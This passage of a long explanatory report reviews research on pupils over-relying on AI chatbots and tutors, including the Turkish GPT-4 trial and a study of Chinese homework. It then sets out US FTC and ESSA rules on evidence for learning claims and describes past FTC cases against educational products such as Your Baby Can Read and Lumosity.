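Recalling something makes it easier to recall again. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had university students read a short passage, then either reread it or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, the rereaders recalled 81 percent of the passage, compared with 75 percent for the other students. A week later, the rereaders recalled 42 percent and the others 56 percent.

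Correcting a mistake takes effort too. A pupil who expands 2(x + 3) = 14 to 2x + 3 = 14 has to notice that the answer doesn't fit the original equation, find the wrong step and work out what should have happened to the 3. If a chatbot gives the answer, x = 4, the homework is right, but the pupil still believes the wrong rule and will probably use it in the exam.

However, *Making AI Tutoring Productive* notes that struggle helps only if pupils have enough support to avoid giving up or repeating attempts that teach them nothing. A hint can get a stuck pupil thinking again, but it can also spare the pupil the thinking that the exercise was meant to practice.

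Pupils often can't tell whether they have learned something, because they judge this partly by how easily the work goes. In a second experiment, Roediger and Karpicke asked students how well they would remember a passage in a week. Those who had only reread it were the most confident and remembered the least. A chatbot's clear explanation can mislead pupils in the same way, because following a solution is much easier than working out how to start one.

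### The experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of over-reliance in schools. The journal PNAS published the paper in 2025. The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a large Turkish high school. It ran in fall 2023 in about 50 classes, with four 90-minute math sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

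One group practiced with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same GPT-4 model but had guidance from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The control group had only its usual materials, such as the textbook. All three groups then took a test without AI.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice grades | Test without help |
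|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. If the control group had averaged 30 out of 100 in both practice and the test, GPT Base pupils would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 on the test, and GPT Tutor pupils about 68 in practice and 30 on the test.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that GPT Base got the math problems right only about half the time, whereas GPT Tutor had the correct solutions. Some of the harm may have come from bad explanations. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school math, which should improve the explanations but also gives pupils more reason to copy the answers.

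The pupils misjudged their own results. In surveys, GPT Base users did not think they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done better on the test than they had, so a company that surveyed its users would have received good reviews of both products.

The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm, but its users did no better on the test than pupils with a textbook, even though it more than doubled their practice grades. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* suggests that they may have lost interest once they realized it wouldn't give answers, much as many pupils ignored Khanmigo. Other restricted tutors have produced gains, including the one in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, where a teacher checked every message.

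The Turkish pupils took each test in the same session as the practice. The trial is therefore good evidence that practice scores can be misleading, but it doesn't show whether the loss would have grown or faded over a school year.

### Guessing and clicking through hints

Pupils were avoiding effort in tutoring software long before they had chatbots. In an intelligent tutoring system, a pupil can click quickly through the hints until the last one gives the answer to the step, or type 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program accepts one. In a 2004 paper, Ryan Baker and colleagues called this "gaming the system" after watching middle school classes use a Cognitive Tutor.

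Pupils who often gamed the system scored substantially lower on a later test than those who never did, even after the researchers accounted for pupils' prior knowledge. Other ways of wasting time, such as chatting with a neighbor, had a much weaker link with poor results. Pupils can still work out a problem themselves after chatting, but not after extracting the answer. The study was not an experiment, though, and pupils who game the system may also care less about math.

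A general chatbot makes over-reliance much easier. Hints in older tutoring programs covered only the problems in the program, and students had to click several times to reach the last hint. A chatbot can answer almost any homework question the first time a student asks.

### Homework at home

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the largest study of what happens when pupils choose their own AI tools. It used up to 30 months of records on 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. Pupils reported when they had first used AI, and the study compared the change in users' scores after that date with the change among pupils who never started.

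After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18 percent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. The drop in exam scores was larger for pupils in the lower grades, mostly aged 12 to 15, than for older pupils.

The exam loss is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. It is hard to believe that homework habits alone could cause a loss that large. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging a pupil's scores across subjects narrows their spread, and that the loss is about half as large on the scale for a single subject. Even that smaller loss, about 0.7 standard deviations, would be more than twice the average gain from human tutoring. The study was not a randomized trial, so some of the loss may have other causes. For example, a pupil who starts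 handing homework to a chatbot may also have just got a phone or lost interest in school.

The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of AI users who finished their homework exceptionally fast and got high marks for it. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams. *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on the study, quotes Google researcher Blake Richards as arguing that AI users do equally well or better once you control for study time. The essay objects that this adjustment removes the main finding, because AI cut the study time.

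The objection is right about the overall effect of AI on these pupils, but Richards's comparison is still useful to a parent because it suggests that a child who keeps doing the work may come to little harm. It gives much less reason to expect a benefit. Strömberg told the essay's author that only 20 AI users ever averaged 75 minutes on homework, the range in which AI users appeared to do better.

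A study of ALEKS, a math program used in US schools and colleges, also found that the effect varies with age. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which the student has to solve by moving things on the screen. Relative to graph problems, time spent on word problems changed as follows in the almost three years after ChatGPT's release:

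| Students | Change in time on word problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | No detectable change |
| Middle school | −9% |
| High school | −31% |
| College | −27% |

The researchers inferred AI use from these times rather than observing it directly. However, the drop on college placement tests appeared only when nobody was supervising, which is hard to explain without some form of cheating. The researchers measured lasting knowledge only in college students. Under supervision, these students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, equivalent to a fall from 60 percent correct to about 53 percent.

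### Pupils have always copied

A common reply is that pupils also copied from friends and answer keys before ChatGPT. They did, and some evidence suggests that chatbots have partly replaced these older methods. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys in which high school students reported little change in cheating since ChatGPT came out, though students may not admit to cheating or may not count what they do as cheating.

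But the Chinese pupils who never used AI could still copy from friends, and so could ALEKS students before 2022. The changes the researchers found in both studies are therefore in addition to ordinary copying.

Chatbots also differ from the older sources in ways that support both sides of the argument. A friend can help only if they have done the same homework, and an answer key covers one book, while a chatbot can handle new questions at any hour. But a chatbot will explain its answer if a pupil asks, which an answer key usually won't.

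### The University of Maryland trial

The University of Maryland trial, in which an AI assistant lowered undergraduates' grades, is weaker evidence that AI tutors harm learning than it first seems. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports that grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations in a comparison of sections of the same course. The estimated drop for all 2,379 students was 0.29 and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90.

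However, only about 15 percent of the students with access ever used the assistant. If those users accounted for all of the 0.37 loss, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, adds that around 40 percent of users had only one session. He argues that one could reasonably dismiss the findings on these grounds.

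His objection is strong. If the loss is real, something other than use of the assistant must explain most of it. Instructors may have changed how they taught, or an official AI tool may have made students feel freer to use others. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching and grading could also have had a large effect on the result.

The assistant was a poor test of tutoring. It answered questions directly unless instructors switched it to a tutoring mode, and only two instructors had that mode on at the end of term. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 0.7 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost as saying "we don't have clear findings from the study." The university has put off a wider release.

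Other trials with adults are more informative about over-reliance. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), university students who got early access to AI help in a course on proofs scored 2.6 points higher on homework but no higher on a midterm without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues found that people who had used AI did worse and gave up sooner once they lost it. But access to AI does not always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which university students who could use ChatGPT freely scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an orthopedics exam that they took without it.

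### Younger pupils tested without help

Few trials have tested pupils under 14 after taking the AI away. In the largest, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an AI tutor slowed middle schoolers down without improving their overall results. The tutor was part of NUMI, a math practice program the researchers built for the trial. After a mistake, pupils without AI saw a worked solution, while the AI tutor took the others through the problem with questions and explanations. A week later, everyone took a short test without help.

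Among pupils who had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, those with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer. Their only better test result was on a question of the kind they had practiced first, and the difference was small. Of the pupils with AI, 40.2 percent answered it correctly, compared with 37.0 percent of those without AI (p = 0.065).

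The restricted tutor did not harm these pupils as GPT Base harmed the Turkish ones, and may have helped slightly. Without AI, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of pupils who reached a streak of three by 29 percentage points, but they did no better a week later. Some may have guessed until they got a lucky run. A company that counts such streaks as "mastery" could report a large gain that disappears within a week.

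*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* summarizes a 2023 trial in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations. On a test without it, the two groups were about level (−0.05). A week later, the AI group was 0.41 ahead at modifying code, but this result was only marginally significant. The AI group therefore had little or no advantage after training, but there was no sign of harm.

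### When children trust a machine that makes mistakes

A child who relies on a machine needs to notice when it is wrong. Psychologists often test this by having a robot name familiar objects, sometimes wrongly, and then name an object the child has never seen. A child who accepts the new name still trusts the robot.

Preschoolers do not believe everything a robot tells them. Brink and Wellman (2018), in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, found that three-year-olds trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, especially if they thought the robots had minds. Li and Yow, in *Do children really have a trust bias?*, tested 120 children aged three and a half to five and a half. The children rejected new names from a robot that had been wrong, but not from a person who had been wrong. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged three to six videos of a robot and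 a person. The children preferred whichever had been right before, and leaned towards the robot when both had been right.

Skepticism seems to grow in the early school years. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* describes a word-guessing game with a partner who gave right answers at first and then wrong ones. Among 168 children aged 4 to 7, the older children trusted the partner less than both the younger children and adults did.

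These results are only partly reassuring because most of the experiments used mistakes that a child could recognize, while a tutor mostly talks about things the child doesn't know yet. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children aged 4 to 6 trusted a voice assistant's science explanations over another child's even when the explanations were circular, like saying that it rains because water falls from the sky. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) cites research in which children were more likely to trust AI too much on unfamiliar subjects. The robots in the experiments also made several mistakes within minutes, whereas a chatbot that is right 98 times out of 100 gives a child little reason to check its answers.

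Older pupils can also be too trusting of AI. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran a workshop with 26 middle school girls, described in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*. The girls trusted ChatGPT too much until they saw its mistakes, and then became disillusioned with it. Showing pupils real errors may be a useful lesson, but a pupil who stops believing a tutor altogether won't learn much from it.

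### Design remedies

The most common remedy is to have the tutor withhold answers. In Turkey this removed most of the harm but produced no gain, and The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) notes that such tutors haven't consistently beaten learning without AI. Tutors can also withhold too much, as in the experiment where college students learned more from an immediate answer and explanation than from hints. Withholding answers also doesn't stop a child doing homework alone from switching to a free chatbot as soon as the tutor becomes annoying.

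Another approach is to make pupils try the problem first. This forces them to recall what they know and gives the tutor a mistake to work on. The NUMI trial offers indirect support. Pupils could sometimes ask for a first hint before answering, and the researchers estimated that these hints accounted for much of the AI group's earliest advantage in recovering from mistakes. But after a mistake on the second question, the AI group was 9.4 percentage points more likely to get the third one right, and 5.9 points of that remained after a cautious adjustment for the hints. A more direct test would compare pupils who had to try first with pupils who could get full help at once, which the trial did not do.

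The remedy best supported by studies of older software is to give a lot of help at first and less as the pupil improves. In experiments that Ron Salden and colleagues published in 2010, a version of Cognitive Tutor began with worked examples and gradually left more steps for students to complete. Students learned most when the program withdrew the examples according to how well each student understood the material. A chatbot tutor could also reduce its help gradually, offering a full explanation on the first problem, one hint on the third and no help on the fifth, but none of the main chatbot trials with school pupils tested this.

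Teaching students how to use AI may help as well. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in which 95 undergraduates reviewed construction engineering. On a test taken without AI, students who had used AI with a structured guide to prompting scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides. Students who had used AI without the guide scored only 0.09 higher than the slides-only group. An effect this large from a small trial is probably an overestimate, and a ten-year-old may find such a guide much harder to follow.

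### Children under eleven

There is very little evidence on over-reliance in primary school. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a 2026 review of ideas for primary math, cites a single study in which a ChatGPT-based system improved word-problem performance, and relies on the Turkish high school trial to illustrate the risk. It suggests, as a plausible prediction rather than a finding, that younger pupils may be less likely to question a chatbot's output because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking.

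Fifth graders in the ALEKS records, mostly aged 10 or 11, spent as long on word problems after ChatGPT's release as before, which is reassuring. Rismanchian and colleagues think the differences between age groups reflect how freely students can use AI on their own. If so, the fifth graders may have avoided over-reliance mainly because they had little access to chatbots, and a parent who buys a ten-year-old an AI tutor would remove that protection.

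## What US law requires behind a learning claim

Because there is so little research on younger children, a company that sells a tutor for ten-year-olds may have no direct evidence that it works. US law lets the company sell the tutor without that evidence, but requires evidence for any factual claim in the advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces this rule and can order a company to stop making a claim. Its main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (quoted in FTC, 2016). Unsupported learning claims usually count as deceptive.

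### When an ad is deceptive

A policy statement by the FTC (1983) sets three conditions for finding an ad deceptive. The ad must say or omit something that is likely to mislead. The consumers it is likely to mislead must be acting reasonably. The claim or omission must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect whether people buy the product or how they use it.

Leaving something out can mislead as badly as a false statement. If a company advertises the average gain of its "users" without mentioning that it counted only the 5 percent who used the product most, every word may be true, but parents will get the wrong idea of what to expect.

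The FTC judges an ad by its overall impression, including what it only implies. A correct explanation further down may not make up for a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. It is not liable for every odd misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

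What counts as reasonable depends on the audience. The FTC would judge a toy commercial aimed at six-year-olds by how an ordinary six-year-old would understand it, and a brochure for a school district's research staff by how readers with their knowledge would understand it.

Materiality is rarely in doubt for a learning claim, because the FTC presumes that buyers care about explicit claims and about whether a product works. The agency also does not have to prove that consumers were actually harmed, according to a legal outline from ANA (2025), the US advertisers' association.

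Companies don't need evidence for puffery, which means boasts too vague or exaggerated for ordinary buyers to take seriously. The FTC generally ignores such boasts. "The most magical study buddy ever" is probably puffery. "Builds critical thinking" is harder to classify, because parents could reasonably take it as a promise that their child will reason better, and researchers could test that. The FTC also considers context. It rejected the puffery defense of a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle," because the phrase made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable.

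### Evidence before the ad runs

In a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment, the FTC decided that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before they make it. It reasoned that buyers shouldn't have to take an "economic gamble" on whether a product will perform as promised, according to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021). A law review article, *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, notes that a claim made without a reasonable basis is illegal even if it is true.

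A company that advertises reading gains in September, before running its first trial, breaks the law even if the trial confirms those gains the following June. The FTC (1984) may consider the later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case or how broad an order to issue, but it does not accept it as a substitute for the evidence the company should have had when it first advertised the gains.

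Six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors, determine how much evidence is enough. The right-hand column suggests how they might apply to a reading app:

| Pfizer factor | A reading app |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A specific gain in reading needs more support than "fun practice" |
| Type of product | Parents can't easily check whether it works |
| Consequences of a false claim | The family wastes money, and a struggling reader may miss out on better help |
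| Benefits of a truthful claim | Families can find cheap help that works |
| Cost of getting the evidence | A school trial costs far more than a survey, but researchers have run many |
| What experts consider reasonable | A sound comparison group, preferably a randomized one |

The FTC is more hesitant to bring a deception case over a cheap product that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who disappoints them will lose repeat business. A learning app may be cheap, but parents can easily misjudge it, as some did with the baby DVD.

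### Claiming a result and claiming proof

US law distinguishes efficacy claims, such as "this app improves reading", from establishment claims, such as "studies prove that this app improves reading". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how the FTC treats them in *POM Wonderful, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), a case about ads for pomegranate juice.

An efficacy claim needs a reasonable basis, which the FTC assesses with the Pfizer factors. The evidence required for an establishment claim depends on what the ad says. A company that advertises "a randomized trial with 2,000 pupils" must have that trial. If it just says "proven," its evidence must be good enough to convince scientists in the field. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, explains that "Two out of three doctors recommend" a product requires a reliable survey with that result.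 A claim that "nine in ten teachers recommend" a product would also require such a survey.

An ad can make an establishment claim without using the word "proven." The juice company POM Wonderful did so by using medical symbols, mentioning journals and boasting of spending millions on research. A graph of test scores beside a university's crest could similarly suggest to parents that a claim is scientifically proven. Mentioning a study doesn't always suggest this, especially if the ad describes the study in enough detail for buyers to judge it.

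"Research-based" is a borderline case, because parents may think researchers tested the product itself. The FTC holds a company to any meaning that at least "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers would be likely to take from an ad, so a company that uses the phrase might need evidence from tests of its own product.

Cautious adjectives give advertisers little legal protection. POM's ads called some of its studies "promising" or "preliminary," but the FTC decided that these words did not change the impression the ads gave, because the ads otherwise described the results in wholly positive terms. The FTC said it might have decided differently if the ads had clearly stated that the evidence was inconclusive.

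Companies are also responsible for claims they make through other people. In an infomercial for the computer game Jungle Rangers, children said they were getting "a lot more 100 percents," and parents, teachers and a child psychiatrist praised the game. The FTC charged the company with making false or unsupported claims about school performance. A parent can sincerely report that a child's grades went up, but usually can't know whether the game caused the improvement.

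Under the 1983 statement, a company may also be liable if an expert quoted in its ad doesn't honestly hold the opinion, or if the ad misrepresents the expert's qualifications or the basis for the opinion. For example, an ad that quotes a reading specialist saying an app "works" could mislead parents if it suggests she studied children's results when she has only seen a demonstration.

### When scientific evidence means a randomized trial

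FTC orders often require "competent and reliable scientific evidence." The POM order's baseline definition was evidence from studies "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results," sufficient in quality and quantity to show that the claim is true. This definition does not specify a type of study, but for claims about treating or preventing disease, the order required at least two randomized, controlled trials with statistically significant results.

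POM had advertised benefits for heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Its evidence had weaknesses that also occur in education research:

- **A small study that larger ones contradicted.** Ten patients who drank the juice had up to 30 percent less thickening in an artery after a year, while nine who didn't drink it got worse. Randomized trials with 73 and 289 patients then found no significant difference, but POM went on advertising the 30 percent.
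- **No comparison group.** In 46 men with prostate cancer, a marker of tumor growth rose more slowly after they started drinking the juice. But they had already had surgery or other treatment, which often has the same effect, much as a year of school raises test scores without a tutor.
- **Choosing the better measure.** Men's answers to a single question about erectile function almost reached statistical significance (p = 0.058). A longer questionnaire that researchers had validated showed no sign of a benefit (p = 0.72), and POM promoted only the first result.

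Medical experts testified that only a randomized trial could establish that the juice prevented or treated these diseases. The court agreed that the FTC could require one trial, but ruled on free speech grounds that it could not require two in every case. A single excellent trial might be convincing, and the rule would then keep useful, truthful information from consumers. The court acknowledged that trials can be expensive, but said a company without one could still make a more limited claim and disclose the weaknesses of its research.

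The ruling does not require a randomized trial for every learning claim. It concerned serious diseases, and the FTC left open how much evidence a general nutrition claim would need. For a tutor, the evidence needed would depend largely on what education researchers require. Most would probably want a randomized trial before saying that a product causes a gain, but the What Works Clearinghouse also accepts well-matched comparison groups, with reservations. A company with several good matched studies might therefore have a reasonable defense.

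An honest mistake is not a defense if the FTC is only seeking to stop the claims. The POM order also applied personally to the company's owners and its former president.

### The four tiers that schools hear about

Companies that sell to schools often cite a different standard. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 (ESSA) encourages schools, and sometimes requires them, to spend federal money on "evidence-based" activities. The U.S. Department of Education's *Using Evidence to Strengthen Education Investments* (2023) quotes the law's definition, which has four tiers:

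| Tier | What the law demands |
|---|---|
| 1. Strong | A statistically significant effect in at least one well-designed, well-run experiment |
| 2. Moderate | The same from a quasi-experiment, which compares similar groups without assigning them at random |
| 3. Promising | The same from a correlational study with "statistical controls for selection bias" |
| 4. Demonstrates a rationale | Good research suggesting that the product is likely to help, and ongoing efforts to study its effects |

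The US Department of Education added conditions to the top two tiers for its competitive grants, including at least 350 participants, more than one site and a sufficient rating under What Works Clearinghouse standards. According to the California Department of Education, interventions funded with federal school improvement money must have Tier 1, 2 or 3 evidence, while the other programs under the law's first four titles also allow Tier 4.

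Few products meet the highest tier. Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence* reports on a review of 150 widely used classroom tools. Among those designed for education, 2 percent met Tier 1, 5 percent Tier 2, 14 percent Tier 3 and 19 percent Tier 4. Tier 4 does not require evidence that a product works, so almost half of the products that met any tier did not have to provide it.

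Tier 3 is the easiest tier to misunderstand. The law uses the word "effect," but a correlational study shows only that pupils who used a product more did better. The U.S. Department of Education's *Tier 3*, a guide for schools, gives the example of two schools that offer a science app to 100 pupils, who can choose whether to use it. The researchers compare the pupils' use of the app with their answers to a survey about seeing themselves as scientists, adjusting for factors such as demographics. They find a positive relationship, which the guide calls promising evidence. But children who are becoming keener on science are more likely to open a science app, and adjusting for demographics doesn't account for that. The guide sensibly has the district wait for stronger evidence before buying the app for everyone.

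A product that does nothing could earn this label. In the earlier example of a useless tutor, the 50 most diligent of 1,000 pupils finished 0.2 standard deviations ahead after adjusting for past scores. If scores a year apart correlate at 0.8, the standard error of that gap is about 0.09, so the result is statistically significant. A company could submit it as Tier 3 evidence, although a careful reviewer might object to the study's design.

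The law also requires only one good study, no matter how many others found no effect. If a company ran five randomized trials of a useless product, the chance of at least one significant positive result would be 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12 percent, and higher if each trial used several tests. The department's 2023 guidance suggests that schools look at what most studies of a product find. America Forward's *Setting the Right Standard* (2026), which is about job training, argues that the legal definition should require considering the full body of evidence.

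The rules around the tiers may soon change. An August proposal from the U.S. Department of Education, *Education Department General Administrative Regulations* (2026), would remove the Clearinghouse from the definitions of the tiers used for grants. The Clearinghouse's ratings would become one of several ways to show that a study is rigorous. Thirty-four organizations oppose the proposal (Langeveld, 2026, *NCME Joins Friends of IES Coalition in Comments Urging Withdrawal*). On December 3 the department also withdrew 118 guidance documents that it considered outdated or unnecessary (Knott, 2026, *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*). The four tiers are in the law, so neither step would abolish them.

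ESSA governs what schools may buy with federal money, while Section 5 governs whether an ad misleads. A product can meet ESSA Tier 3 even though its maker would mislead parents by calling it proven. *ESSA Tiers of Evidence vs. Evidence for ESSA*, a page for districts from the reading software company Lexia, correctly states that Tier 3 studies are not experiments. It also states that they show "meaningful links between program use and improved student performance," which a busy reader could easily take to mean that the program caused the improvement.

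### One claim, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a company advertises a reading app to parents of six-year-olds with the line "Children gain three months of reading in ten weeks." Ten weeks is about 2.3 months, so a typical child would gain about that much without the app. If "three months" means total progress, the app adds about three weeks. But many parents would reasonably think the app adds three months to what their child would have learned anyway, so the company needs evidence for that meaning too. At the conversion rate Accelerate used for LitLab, the first meaning implies an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations and the second about 0.4 to 0.6.

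Parents would also assume that the app causes the gain, and that an ordinary child can expect it. The exact number suggests that somebody measured the gain, so the FTC might treat the line as an establishment claim even though it mentions no study. The company might have any of these kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Possible ESSA tier | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 2,000 parents, 85 percent of whom say their child reads better | None | "85 percent of the parents we surveyed say their child reads better" |
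| Heavy users gained three months more than light users, after adjusting for earlier scores | Tier 3 | "Children who used the app more made faster progress, but we don't know if the app was the reason" |
| Randomized trial with 2,000 pupils aged 11 to 13, with an effect of 0.11 | Tier 1, for that age group | "In a randomized trial, the app improved reading among pupils aged 11 to 13" |

The survey doesn't support the ad. It has no comparison group, parents can't measure reading progress in months, and those who stopped using the app may not have answered. Even the narrower claim could mislead if the rest of the ad suggested that the app caused the improvement.

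The comparison of heavy and light users is better because it uses test scores, but it has the same problem as the useless tutor example. It also describes only heavy users, while the company advertises a gain for "children" in general. The company could argue that education researchers sometimes accept studies without random assignment, but those researchers would want a comparison with similar children who didn't have the app, not with its light users.

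The randomized trial is good evidence for a different age group. The 11-year-olds in the trial could already read, while a six-year-old is still learning to sound out words. EdSurge's *Department of Education Issues Long-Awaited Edtech Guidance for States and Districts* quotes an August 2026 letter urging schools to ask "for whom" a tool works. Under the Department of Education's 2023 guidance, evidence from a different population may qualify a product only for a lower tier.

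The "three months" figure would be wrong for younger children even if the app worked equally well for them. An effect of 0.11 equals three months at the rate Accelerate used for middle schoolers, but less than one month at the rate it used for the early grades.

The company would need a sound trial with children of about six, using a reading test that doesn't favor the app, to keep the original line. If parents take the three months to mean extra progress, the average child given the app would have to gain around 0.4 standard deviations or more over ten weeks. LitLab's estimate of 0.38, which may be inflated, would only just reach that at the most generous rate.

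## How regulators have acted on learning claims

A company that advertised three extra months of reading progress based on a parent survey would probably be breaking the law, but the FTC might never act against it. The agency does not approve ads in advance, and the sellers of children's learning products it has acted against had mostly promised far more.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over an AI tutor's learning claims. This is hard to confirm, because small settlements attract little attention and the agency usually keeps its investigations confidential. The older cases are still the best guide to what an AI company risks by exaggerating how much children will learn.

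The makers of six such products settled with the FTC between 1994 and 2016. The agency files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, and settling is not an admission of wrongdoing. No court decided whether any of the six products worked.

### Promises to teach anyone to read

Hooked on Phonics is a home reading program that Gateway Educational Products once sold on cassettes. The advertising industry's own review body, the national advertising division of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, was the first to object to its ads. The Los Angeles Times' *Gateway Gets the Words Out With Ads* describes a commercial in which a man said he had been unable to read for 46 years, then read a 120-page book after one 18-minute cassette. In 1991 the division found that the "book" was a workbook of unconnected words. It also found no support for claims that learners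 needed no tutor and that the program worked for any reading disability.

Gateway agreed to address these concerns, but three years later the FTC objected to very similar claims. According to the FTC's *Gateway Educational Products, Ltd., et al.; Proposed Consent Agreement* (1994), Gateway had no reasonable basis for saying that the program would quickly teach people with any reading disability to read, that it worked at home without a teacher or tutor, or that nearly one million students had learned to read at home with it.

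The final order, issued in 1995, covered every educational product Gateway sold. It required the company to have reliable evidence for any educational benefit it claimed, and scientific evidence "when appropriate." Gateway also could not present a testimonial as typical without evidence that the experience was typical. The order required no payment.

Thousands of people commented on the settlement, and the FTC had to explain that it had not challenged phonics, the method of teaching children to sound out words. It also explained that it had not questioned whether the program worked when a parent or other literate person helped, and that anyone could still buy it. Hooked on Phonics may well have helped many children, even though Gateway claimed more in its ads than it could support.

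In 2012 the FTC charged that the company behind Your Baby Can Read had falsely claimed that the program taught nine-month-olds to read and that scientific studies proved it. The program cost about $200 and included videos, flash cards and pop-up books for children aged three months to five years. One infomercial showed a two-year-old apparently reading from *Charlotte's Web*, and her mother said the girl read her first Harry Potter book at three. The FTC alleged that the company had no competent and reliable scientific evidence that the program could produce such results.

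The FTC could act two years before Susan Neuman's study of a baby reading product came out, because it did not have to show that babies can't learn to read.

The settlement barred the company and its former chief executive from using the name "Your Baby Can Read." The FTC later explained to advertisers that a product's name can be a misleading claim. An AI company that called its product "Two Sigma Tutor" might face the same objection.

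The FTC's case against the company behind Your Baby Can Read came too late to protect most customers. The company had sold the program since at least January 2008, and a campaign group complained to the FTC in April 2011. Adweek's *FTC Says 'Your Baby Can Read' Ads Are Fiction* reports that the company had already closed when the agency filed charges in 2012.

Robert Titzer, who created the program, did not settle until 2014. He had endorsed it as an expert in infant research, but the FTC alleged he had not done the testing such an expert normally would. The FTC order barred him from making unsubstantiated claims for any product that teaches reading. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, reports that campaigners later accused him of breaking that order with a product called "Your Baby Can Learn!" The company replied that it had supporting studies and that the earlier case had settled before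 a judge heard all the science. It is unclear whether the FTC acted on the accusation.

### Promises of better grades and higher IQs

WordSmart sold study programs to parents of school-age children for between $15 and $300. According to the FTC, it guaranteed that 20 hours of use would raise a student's grades by at least one grade point, such as from a C to a B, and SAT score by at least 200 points. By comparison, pupils in the second year of the Tennessee trial practiced on Khan Academy for about 11 hours, and the effect was 0.08 standard deviations. The FTC called WordSmart's guarantees false and unsubstantiated. The 2014 order prohibited the company from misrepresenting its products' effects on grades, test scores or IQ.

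Focus Education, the company behind Jungle Rangers, charged $214.75 for the game and related materials. Besides its testimonials, it advertised "scientifically proven memory and attention brain training exercises," and its website implied that the benefits were permanent. The FTC alleged that the company had no such proof. Permanent benefits are especially hard to prove because doing so would take a trial that followed children for years. After a public comment period, the FTC approved a final order that requires competent and reliable scientific evidence for claims that a product improves children's thinking, behavior or schoolwork.

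In 2016 the FTC charged that Lumos Labs did not have the science to support its advertising for Lumosity, a set of 40 brain-training games. The games were not specifically for children, but the company promised better performance in school as well as at work. It also claimed that users would reach their "full potential in every aspect of life" by playing for 10 to 15 minutes three or four times a week. The FTC further charged that the company had collected some of its testimonials through contests, with prizes including an iPad, without disclosing this.

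The Lumosity order requires scientific evidence for claims about "real-world performance." Higher scores in the games would not be enough, because they are not evidence that players improve at tasks outside the games.

In another 2016 case, the FTC alleged that LearningRx, which offered brain training through more than 80 franchised centers, made unfounded claims about school grades, college admission tests, and health conditions such as ADHD and autism. LearningRx had also described its training as 10 times more cost-effective than tutoring. The order bars the company from making unsubstantiated claims that its training is better than academic tutoring. This would be a useful warning for anyone planning to advertise an AI tutor as better than a human one.

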